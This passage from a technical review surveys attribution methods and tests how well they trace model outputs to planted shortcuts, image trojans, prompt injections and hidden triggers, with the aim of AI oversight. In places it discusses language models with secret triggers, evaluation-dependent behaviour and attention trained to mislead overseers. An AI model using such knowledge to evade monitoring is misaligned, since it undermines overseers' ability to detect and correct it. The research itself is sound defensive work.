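The researchers trained BERT and an LSTM on the mixed data and checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts whose labels all followed the shortcut, every model trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the shortcuts. Nothing else in the altered texts could have indicated the label, so the made-up tokens must have determined the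 answers.

This check matters because a word can indicate the label even if the model doesn't use it. For example, *GECOBench* (2024) includes male, female and non-binary versions of each sentence, so the researchers know which words indicate the label. But BERT already has gender associations from its original training, and may also respond to other words.

Bastings and colleagues tested four classes of method: gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and LIME, which works from altered copies of the text. They measured precision, the share of the top-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut. They used the top token for the simplest shortcut and the top two for the others. Picking a token at random from a 20-token sentence would give a precision of about 0.05. The table shows the range across the three datasets.

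| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean of coordinates | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
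| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The simplest method, the length of the gradient vector, did best on BERT. It found nearly every planted token, although some researchers had dismissed it because it gives only positive scores. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline did no better than a single gradient multiplied by the input, and raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. Using a mask token as the baseline helped a good deal. But when Bastings and colleagues explained the model's probability instead of the raw score behind it, precision for the one-token shortcut in the Wikipedia comments fell from 0.69 to 0.28.

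How people reduce a token's gradient to one number matters just as much. Suppose the gradient is (3, −3, 0.2, −0.1). Its length is about 4.2, but the mean of its coordinates is only 0.025, because the large values cancel. A second token with a gradient of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a length of only 0.2 but a mean of 0.1, so the mean ranks the second token higher. At about the same time, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used means and found planted tokens in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues think the choice of mean explains that result.

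This doesn't conflict with the randomization tests on BERT, where integrated gradients looked the same in a random model unless the signs were kept. That happened because integrated gradients include a factor from the token's embedding. The plain gradient has no such factor, so taking its length doesn't cause the same problem.

The good result for gradients didn't carry over to the LSTM, where the gradient's length typically ranked one token of a pair high and the other much lower. For the token-in-context shortcut in the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to go down to the 26th-ranked token, on average, to see both. Gradient times input had perfect precision on the LSTM with the one-token shortcut, but only 0.35 when the shortcut in IMDB reviews needed two tokens, so validating it only on one-token shortcuts would have greatly overstated its reliability.

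These shortcuts are easier to find than most real ones, since the tokens are new to the model and predict the label perfectly. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Even a perfect score leaves out part of the rule. With the ordered pair, an ideal heat map highlights #0 and #1 whichever comes first, so the reader can't tell from it that their order decides the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores don't reveal a model's logic or the interactions between its inputs.

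### Names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more natural cue in GPT-2, a small generative model, while training it to classify film reviews. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, and the two names were in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Putting the actor from the negative reviews into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the actor from the positive reviews into negative test reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with the misleading name.

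Reviews ordinarily mention actors, so a high score for an actor's name isn't surprising by itself. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore made two versions of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the "bad" actor's name inserted and one with a random name, and checked how well each method's scores separated the two. LIME and their own method both did better than integrated gradients. Their method finds attention heads that push the answer strongly towards one label, then multiplies each token's attention weight in those heads by how strongly the information at that position favours a label. This corrects one fault of raw attention, which ignores the information being weighted. The method takes one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

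When they switched those heads off, the average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 percentage points to 6, which is better evidence of reliance than any of the scores. But their method inherits another problem from attention. If the model has gathered a sentence's sentiment at its full stop, the full stop gets the high score instead of the words that expressed the sentiment.

A planted cause can also expose a difference between what triggers a behaviour and what carries it out. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a language model with a planted trigger that makes it continue in French. In late layers, an internal feature can get a high attribution because it helps produce French words, even though changing it doesn't control the trigger. The attribution measures the feature's contribution to the French output, but an investigator would want to know what caused the switch.

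### When nobody suspects the cause

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. Overseers often don't, and a method that can confirm a suspected shortcut may be useless for finding one they don't already suspect.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with image classifiers that estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or identified dog breeds. In each case they tied one class to an irrelevant signal: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They measured reliance on the signal by adding it to images that the model had put in other classes and counting how often the model switched to the tied class. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it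 happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They then compared heat maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomization tests. The ideal map for a spurious model highlights the signal and nothing else. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| What they compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
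| Spurious model on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods highlight the tag when the model relies on it. But the values in the second row are nearly as high, even though that model ignores the tag. On dog breeds, the normal model's gradient maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious model's were (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relies on it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

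The third row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert her. This is convincing for Guided Backprop, whose maps for the two models look much alike. It is less clear for the other methods, whose maps had a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But maps from two normal models might differ just as much, and an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals.

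Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants were warned that the model might rely on spurious signals. When the model did rely on them, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heat maps, whether or not participants had the warning. So the heat maps made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group with a median of 2 had the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user names in advance.

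False alarms also cast doubt on one of the best-known successes of attribution. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that a heat map had exposed a horse classifier's reliance on a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, recreated this situation under controlled conditions with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats did, so the watermark was uninformative. The third had no watermarks.

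Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test pictures regardless of which training set the model had seen. Whether a picture contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Yet the models behaved differently. The model trained on informative watermarks scored 0.92 on similar pictures and 0.79 once watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs, on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance. The horse classifier may well have relied on its watermark, but the heat map would probably have looked similar if it hadn't.

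Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which also caused trouble in the randomization tests on images. Signed token scores may do better, but a method could still highlight an odd-looking token that the model ignores. The tests by Bastings and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, because they computed precision only on models that had learned the shortcut. An overseer can check for this by computing the same map for a version of the model from before the training in question, if one exists.

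An attribution can also miss a cause when the cause is something missing from the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognize sheep by a patch that researchers had added to the training pictures. When it saw a sheep without the patch, it often answered "cow". GradCAM highlighted the sheep, because there was no patch to highlight. Likewise, if a language model is careful only when a prompt contains the word "evaluation", no token in an ordinary prompt will explain a careless answer, and someone would have to think of adding the word to find the cause.

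### Trojans in image networks

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) made the search more like a security problem by planting trojans, which are associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. They planted 12 in an ImageNet classifier by altering a small part of its training data. Four triggers were patches, or small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the classifier label a photograph "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jelly beans, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork. Each patch appeared in only one of every 3,000 training images, but the patches later produced the planted answer 92 to 98% of the time.

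Casper and colleagues gave attribution methods an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a patch. They ran each of 16 methods from a standard software library on 100 such images in two networks and measured the correlation between the method's map and the patch's true location. For comparison they used an edge detector, as in the randomization tests. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, beat it modestly on average, and the remaining ten, including integrated gradients, did not.

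This measure can give a faithful map too low a score. If a network recognizes the smiley face by its eyes alone, a faithful map would highlight only the eyes and correlate poorly with the whole patch. However, an engineer who has the triggering image could notice the smiley face just by looking. Finding the trigger without such an image is harder, and an attribution method then has no triggering input to score. The same problem arises with a language model that has a secret trigger or a hidden behaviour if no one has yet found a prompt that brings it out.

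Casper and colleagues used feature synthesis for that task, which constructs images that produce a chosen answer. They showed the results of nine such methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. The best individual methods did much better than the 12.5% expected by chance, but none reached 50% on average, and no method worked for the style triggers. Casper and colleagues add that trojans are probably easier to find than ordinary faults, because training tends to make the link between trigger and answer unusually strong.

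### A proof that some scores can't answer some questions

Poor experimental results might come from poor settings, as with the choice of baseline on BERT. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no choice of settings would be enough to fix one large family of methods.

The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output over a set of baseline examples). It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions that each take one input feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, have both properties.

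The question is how the output would change if one feature moved a little from its current value. A user has two hypotheses, for instance that the output would rise and that it would fall, and chooses between them using only the attribution scores. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly switching to the second. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

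specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, so the best possible rule is no better than guessing.

A model with one input is enough to see why. Let the input be t = 1 and the baseline t = 0, and compare two models:

f(t) = t

g(t) = (11/9)t up to t = 0.9, and 2 − t from there on

g rises to 1.1 at t = 0.9 and falls back to 1 at t = 1. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With only one input, completeness leaves no choice, and t gets a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both. Integrated gradients confirm this for g: the slope is 11/9 over a distance of 0.9, which contributes 1.1, and −1 over the last 0.1, which contributes −0.1. But at t = 1, the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is −1. If t is an applicant's income and the output is a credit score, a small rise in income helps the applicant under f and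 hurts under g. The attribution is 1 either way.

The opposite also happens. Suppose h falls in a straight line from 5 at t = 0 to 0.8 at t = 0.8, and equals t from there upwards. Near t = 1, h and f are identical, but the score of t under h is 1 − 5 = −4. Someone who reads a negative score as "more of this lowers the output" would be wrong there, because h rises with t.

The general proof uses the same trick. It starts with any behaviour near the current input and a model that has this behaviour but depends only on the feature in question. Linearity means the method must score that feature as if it were the only input. Completeness then makes the score equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Changing the function away from the current input can change the baseline output without affecting the local behaviour, so one can produce any score. One can therefore build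 two models with the same score, one for each hypothesis. If the user's rule chooses the second hypothesis with probability p given that score, specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p, so their sum can't exceed 1.

The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models is flexible enough to bend in this way. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

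### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover methods outside the family, such as the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that you can always use the gradient to tell whether a sufficiently small change would matter. In the example, the gradient is +1 for f and −1 for g. Leave-one-out scores and attention weights aren't complete either, but they have the problems described earlier.

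It is also a worst-case result. A particular trained network might never bend like g, and knowing how developers trained it could rule such shapes out. To see whether the problem is confined to unusual models, Bilodeau and colleagues considered functions of the form atⁿ − t, where n is fixed at 2 or more and a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear method gives a score with the wrong sign at t = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

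They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to changes in that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

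These results are consistent with the success of integrated gradients at finding planted tokens in an LSTM. That test measured whether the method could find the token that determined the label, in models that had learned a strong and simple rule, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues studied what a modest change in one feature would do. Their theorem also assumes that features vary continuously, but an overseer usually wants to know what would happen if one word replaced another. The two-cue example is a closer guide to that question. In that example, integrated gradients and Shapley values couldn't distinguish a redundant cue from a necessary one.

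*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. This is because equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair. Caraker and colleagues checked the four-line proof in the proof assistant Lean, and found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They wrongly describe Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist; integrated gradients have both. The instability isn't an error in an overseer's heat map of one fixed model, but a ranking from last month's version may not hold for this month's, even if the two behave alike.

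### Naming the question and asking the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by more than ε when a feature moves by up to δ. Try n random values in that range, and report that the model is sensitive if any of them changes the output by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm about a model that ignores the feature. If the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature, the probability of catching a sensitive model is at least

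1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark requires roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

Tests on text can need fewer runs, because an overseer rarely has to try every possible change. Replacing "audit" with 20 other words that fit the sentence takes 20 runs, or a few hundred if the model's answers vary by chance. These runs show directly whether those replacements change the output. But someone must already suspect "audit", so the problem of finding an unknown cause remains.

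*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for possible shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method then uses statistical tests on two separate parts of the data to select the patterns associated with a particular label. In MNLI, a large inference dataset, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", with an odds ratio of 2.86. A model trained on the data may or may not have learned this association.

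Ravuru and Srivastava therefore test the model next. They look for examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label isn't the one that usually goes with it, and check whether the model still leans towards the usual label. If it does, they have another language model rewrite the text to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and measure how far the probability of that label falls. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not rely on patterns linked to "contradiction" that BERT used, although both were trained on the same data. For sentiment classifiers, the procedure found patterns correlated with the labels but no evidence that the models used them.

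The method can find only patterns that the language model proposes and can write as a program, and it needs the training data, which an outside overseer of a large model seldom has. When a text contains several patterns, the rewriting model removes them together by default. This prevents a remaining pattern from masking the effect of removing another, but the method can then attribute an effect to a pattern that the classifier ignores, when a different pattern removed with it was responsible. A stricter version, which Ravuru and Srivastava used on a dataset of toxic comments, removes one pattern and leaves the others in place.

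## Tracing an answer to its source in a long prompt

An AI agent may read tens of thousands of tokens before it acts, including instructions, files, web pages and its own earlier messages. If it then deletes a customer's backups, an overseer will want to know which passage led to that. Trying every edit of such a prompt would take far too long, so the overseer needs a method that narrows the search to a few passages. Most of the tests described so far used much shorter texts, and long prompts are harder.

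### A known source among irrelevant text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven attribution methods on long needle-in-a-haystack prompts. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated passage, with a system prompt (general instructions to the model) before the passage and a question about the password after it. The names are invented, so the model can get "Yin" only from the hidden sentence.

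Once the model had answered correctly, the researchers scored every input token for its importance to the output "Yin". They counted any score on the system prompt, the hidden sentence or the question as correct, and any score on the rest of the text as an error. The table gives the errors for the researchers' own method, ABO, and for six of the seven other methods. They published only a chart for the seventh, attention rollout.

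| Share of the total score on irrelevant text (%) | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 92.5 | 98.1 | 92.8 | 99.3 |
| Gradient, length | 88.5 | 97.7 | 89.8 | 98.8 |
| Gradient times input | 87.8 | 98.3 | 86.4 | 98.2 |
| TokenSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 82.3 | 94.8 | 84.5 | 96.3 |
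| TDD (based on token distributions) | 84.4 | 96.6 | 86.7 | 95.6 |
| AtMan | 80.1 | 95.7 | 79.8 | 96.9 |
| AT2 (learned attention) | 78.9 | 93.4 | 79.6 | 94.4 |
| ABO | 58.3 | 81.2 | 54.7 | 84.6 |

Much of the misplaced score went to common words such as "the" and "of", and to sentence and paragraph breaks.

These very poor figures partly reflect how the test adds up scores. In the 10,000-token prompts, only about 72 tokens counted as relevant. AT2 put 5.6% of its score on them, so the average relevant token scored about eight times as high as the average irrelevant one, compared with only about three times as high at 1,000 tokens. AT2 therefore separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better in the longer prompts, but its error grew because small scores added up over ten times as much text. The length of the gradient did badly on both measures, since the average relevant token scored only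 about one and a half times as high as the average irrelevant one at both prompt lengths.

The test can also make a method look better than it is. A method that put its whole score on the first token of the system prompt, where attention often collects anyway, would have no error, even though it would never highlight the password.

### Optimizing the attention to each token

Attention bias optimization (ABO) grew out of an experiment with three contradictory passwords in one prompt. The model tended to choose the first one. When Zhang and colleagues added a growing bonus to the attention scores of the second message, the probability of the password in that message rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer switched.

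To explain an output, ABO gives each input token an adjustable bias αᵢ and adds it to the attention scores for that token in every head and layer. It then searches for the biases that minimize

−log p(output | input, α) + λ Σ σ(αᵢ)

The first part is small when the biases make the output likely. In the second part, σ turns each bias into a number between 0 and 1, so every high bias adds to the loss. λ sets how much it adds. Only tokens that help produce the output should keep a high bias, and each token's bias serves as its score.

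Zhang and colleagues report gains of 10 to 30%. ABO put 8 to 25 percentage points more of its score on relevant text than the best older method in each setting, though most of its score still went to irrelevant text.

A second experiment measured how well the methods rank tokens. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from prompts with questions about Wikipedia articles. After they deleted 95% of the tokens, Qwen 3 14B answered 51% of the questions correctly with ABO's choice of tokens and 36% with AT2's. After they deleted half, it answered 82% correctly with ABO and 81% with AT2, compared with 46% for a baseline that treats all tokens alike. So AT2 can find the more useful half of a prompt, even though it did very poorly on the password test.

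A more basic weakness of ABO is that a high bias shows only that attending to a token makes the output more likely, which doesn't prove that the model relied on the token in the original run. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong because it overlooked or misread something in the question, such as the word "remaining". They chose the neglected words by hand and raised the attention to them, which corrected 45 of the answers. Extra attention can therefore make a model use a word it had neglected. ABO also has to run a new optimization for each output, and its results vary somewhat from run to run.

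### Removing passages at random

Removing text gives more direct evidence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "context attribution" for tracing a statement to the parts of the prompt that led the model to make it. Those parts don't always support the statement. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, nothing in the prompt supports the claim, but context attribution should still find that sentence.

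ContextCite divides the prompt into sentences and runs the model on random selections of them, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2. For each run it records the probability p of the original answer and converts it to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better. It then fits a linear model that predicts the logit from the presence or absence of each sentence, and uses each sentence's weight as its score.

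Suppose an agent issued a refund after reading passage A, a customer's complaint, passage B, the refund policy, and passage C, the shop's opening hours. Four runs give these results:

| Passages kept | Probability of the refund | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.27 | −1 |
| C | 0.02 | −4 |

Adding A to C raises the logit from −4 to 0, so A has a weight of 4. Adding B to C raises it from −4 to −1, so B has a weight of 3. A and B together give a logit of 3, so the logit with no passages must be 3 − 4 − 3 = −4. The logit with C alone is also −4, so C has a weight of 0. The refund depended on both the complaint (A) and the policy (B), and not on the opening hours (C).

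A real prompt has many more sentences, but a typical statement depends on only a few of them. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most small weights to exactly zero. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence text about Antarctica.

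Redundant passages cause trouble here too. Suppose A and B contain the same instruction, and the logit is 3 if either is present and −4 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives both passages 0. The best linear fit over all combinations gives each of them 3.5, so ContextCite would do better than leave-one-out and find both. But it would also predict that removing one copy lowers the logit by 3.5, when doing so changes nothing. If there were ten copies, only about one random run in 1,000 would remove them all, so 32 runs would probably show no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear model to fail in such cases. They suggest setting aside a few runs and checking whether the scores predict them, which an overseer can do for any single prompt.

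ContextCite did well at finding prompt injections in documents. For one type of attack on Llama 3 8B, it gave the injected text the top score in 90 of the 91 cases where the attack had worked. For 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so 90% of the time. In another test, the researchers planted text meant to stop Phi-3-mini from summarizing Wikipedia articles. For an article about Tupper Lake in New York, ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, rather than the planted text. The researchers found that the model refused to summarize this article even without the planted text, so the score was not the mistake it first appeared to be.

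### Cheaper ways to predict a removal

With 32 runs, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, although the same runs can be used to explain every sentence in the answer. Exact leave-one-out scores take even more compute when a text has more than 32 sentences.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out scores. One reuses the stored computation for the text before the removed sentence, which saves up to half the work and changes the scores only by rounding errors. Another scores whole paragraphs first, and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. This should lose little, because on multi-document questions a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The largest saving comes from scoring a big model's answer with a small model from the same family.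 Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and the correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Together the shortcuts can be more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out, and can take about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer.

Using the small model is risky for oversight, however. If developers gave the large model a hidden behaviour in later training, the small model probably doesn't have it and may give a low score to the sentence that triggered it. Liu and colleagues describe a safer version, in which the small model only makes a shortlist and the large model scores it. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sentences included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores, but the shortlist could still miss a trigger.

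AT2, the best of the older methods in the password test, makes another use of removals. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the fact that attention heads do different jobs. In one football report, a head attended to the lengths of the field goals that the answer mentioned, while others attended to unrelated words. AT2 therefore learns a coefficient θ for every head h in every layer l:

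score of a passage = Σ θₗₕ × (attention from the answer to the passage in head h of layer l)

Suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.3 and passage B 0.02, while another gives A 0.05 and B 0.6. Averaging the heads gives 0.175 for A and 0.31 for B. If the first head's coefficient is 2 and the second's is 0, the scores become 0.6 for A and 0.04 for B, so A now ranks higher.

The coefficients come from 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. AT2 fits them so that the scores predict the effects of those removals as closely as possible. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. This largely answers the objection from 2019 that nobody had shown how well attention weights reflect an input's effect on the output, because AT2 checks each head against the effects of deletion before using it. The coefficients also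 worked well on new tasks after training on a general dataset. But they are specific to one model, and an overseer can't assume that they stay accurate after further training, or for a model whose developer has deliberately trained its attention to mislead.

### How well the scores predict removals

To check a set of scores, researchers remove passages at random many times and add up the scores of the passages that remain each time. The rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer shows how well the scores predict removals. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, report these correlations for Llama 3 8B:

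| Method | Questions on a Wikipedia article | Multi-document questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for long prompts that uses a guided search to reduce the number of runs. TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar internal states. ContextCite has an advantage in Trinh and colleagues' comparison because it fits its scores to the same kind of random removals that the comparison uses. On the larger Qwen 3 32B, its lead over AttriBoT shrank to 0.02 or less on all three tasks. The comparison didn't include AT2, but in its own paper AT2 predicted the effects of removals about as well as a ContextCite-style fit with many runs, even on a model where averaged attention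 did poorly.

Trinh and colleagues then tested how the scores change when a model already knows what a passage says. They trained models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared the scores before and after training. The rankings changed considerably, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also tended to fall, because removing a passage has less effect on a model that has learned its contents. The scores did not show which passages the model had already learned. The best method got this right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

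Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. That seems too harsh if the question is what the model would have done without the passage, since a model can answer without it when the fact is already stored in its weights. This is the two-cue problem again, with the weights supplying one cue. A low score doesn't mean that the passage is irrelevant or that it doesn't support the answer.

Even without extra training, passages can often substitute for each other. Each prompt in this experiment had six passages. With only the three that TracLLM ranked highest, Qwen 3 32B kept all the accuracy it had gained from the full set. But removing those three eliminated only 44% of that gain, because the other three contained much of the same information.

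### Influence through the model's own sentences

Suppose a prompt mentions a man's birth year, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If an overseer uses ContextCite to trace the age, it may find no source in the prompt. ContextCite scores the second sentence with the first still in place, so the model can get the year from its own answer even after ContextCite removes it from the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among ContextCite's limitations. This limitation matters more for models that write pages of reasoning before they answer, since the answer may depend on the prompt almost entirely through that reasoning.

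Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. For each sentence the model wrote, CAGE uses an ordinary attribution method to score the prompt and the model's earlier sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that each sentence's incoming scores sum to one. Then it follows every path back to the prompt, multiplies the scores along each path and adds up the results. If A is the matrix of direct scores and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is A(I − A)⁻¹.

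Suppose a prompt has two passages, P1 and P2. The model writes an intermediate sentence that gets 0.9 of its score from P1 and 0.1 from P2. Its final answer gets 0.7 from the intermediate sentence, 0.1 directly from P1 and 0.2 directly from P2. The direct scores make P2 look twice as important as P1. Adding the influence that passes through the intermediate sentence gives P1 a total of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and P2 a total of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

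Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths questions with irrelevant sentences added. They counted a necessary sentence as covered if its share of the total was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE raised coverage from 19% to 44% with deletion scores on Qwen 3 4B, but lowered it from 16% to 15% with integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B. Coverage was higher with CAGE in 17 of 20 such comparisons. CAGE also did better in all 80 deletion tests they tabulated for three datasets, though sometimes by as little as 0.001.

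The calculation relies on some strong assumptions. A model might read Tom's age in one passage and his city in another, write "Tom is 34 and lives in Boston", and then work out his birth year. CAGE would credit both passages for the birth year, because it doesn't track which part of the sentence mattered. Setting negative scores to zero hides any passage that counted against the action, such as a warning the agent ignored. And because the scores must sum to one, CAGE assigns the text as much total influence on a sentence the model wrote almost entirely from memory as on one it copied. An overseer can avoid these assumptions by removing the passage and having the model write its reasoning again, but this takes many runs because the reasoning varies by chance.

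An agent's actions usually depend on a chain of earlier steps, so indirect influence is normal. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) scores each earlier step for its contribution to an action, then scores the sentences within the steps. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) objects to methods that look for a single "primary" component. Its auditor asks a question in ordinary language, such as which policy an action was based on or where one of its parameters came from, and gets back an ordered chain of evidence. It is hard to say which approach works best because researchers have had no consistent way to compare methods across different kinds of agent behaviour, a problem noted in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for the task.

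### Sentences or single words

Most of these methods score sentences or passages, which has several advantages over scoring words. A text with one sentence missing is usually still normal English, so the model is less likely to react to the gap itself. There are also far fewer sentences than words to test, and the effect of removing several sentences is closer to the sum of their separate effects. In "do not delete the backups", removing "not" reverses the instruction and removing "delete" makes it meaningless, so adding up separate word scores can't describe the words' combined effect. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to single words in a reading-comprehension dataset, its scores predicted the effects of removals less accurately than they had for sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more strongly than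 sentences do.

Sentences aren't fully independent either. If a text mentions John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

The main drawback of scoring whole sentences is the loss of detail. Suppose the top-scoring sentence is "The audit team needs the quarterly totals by Friday." A reader can't tell from its score whether the hint that someone is checking affected the answer, or only the request did. Changing just the word "audit" can help separate the two, and is practical once the search has narrowed to one sentence.

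A cue spread across many sentences is harder to find. If a model becomes cautious because the whole prompt reads like a test, each sentence may contribute only a little, and ContextCite's regression tends to set those small weights to zero.

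## Attention patterns as alarms for backdoors and injected instructions

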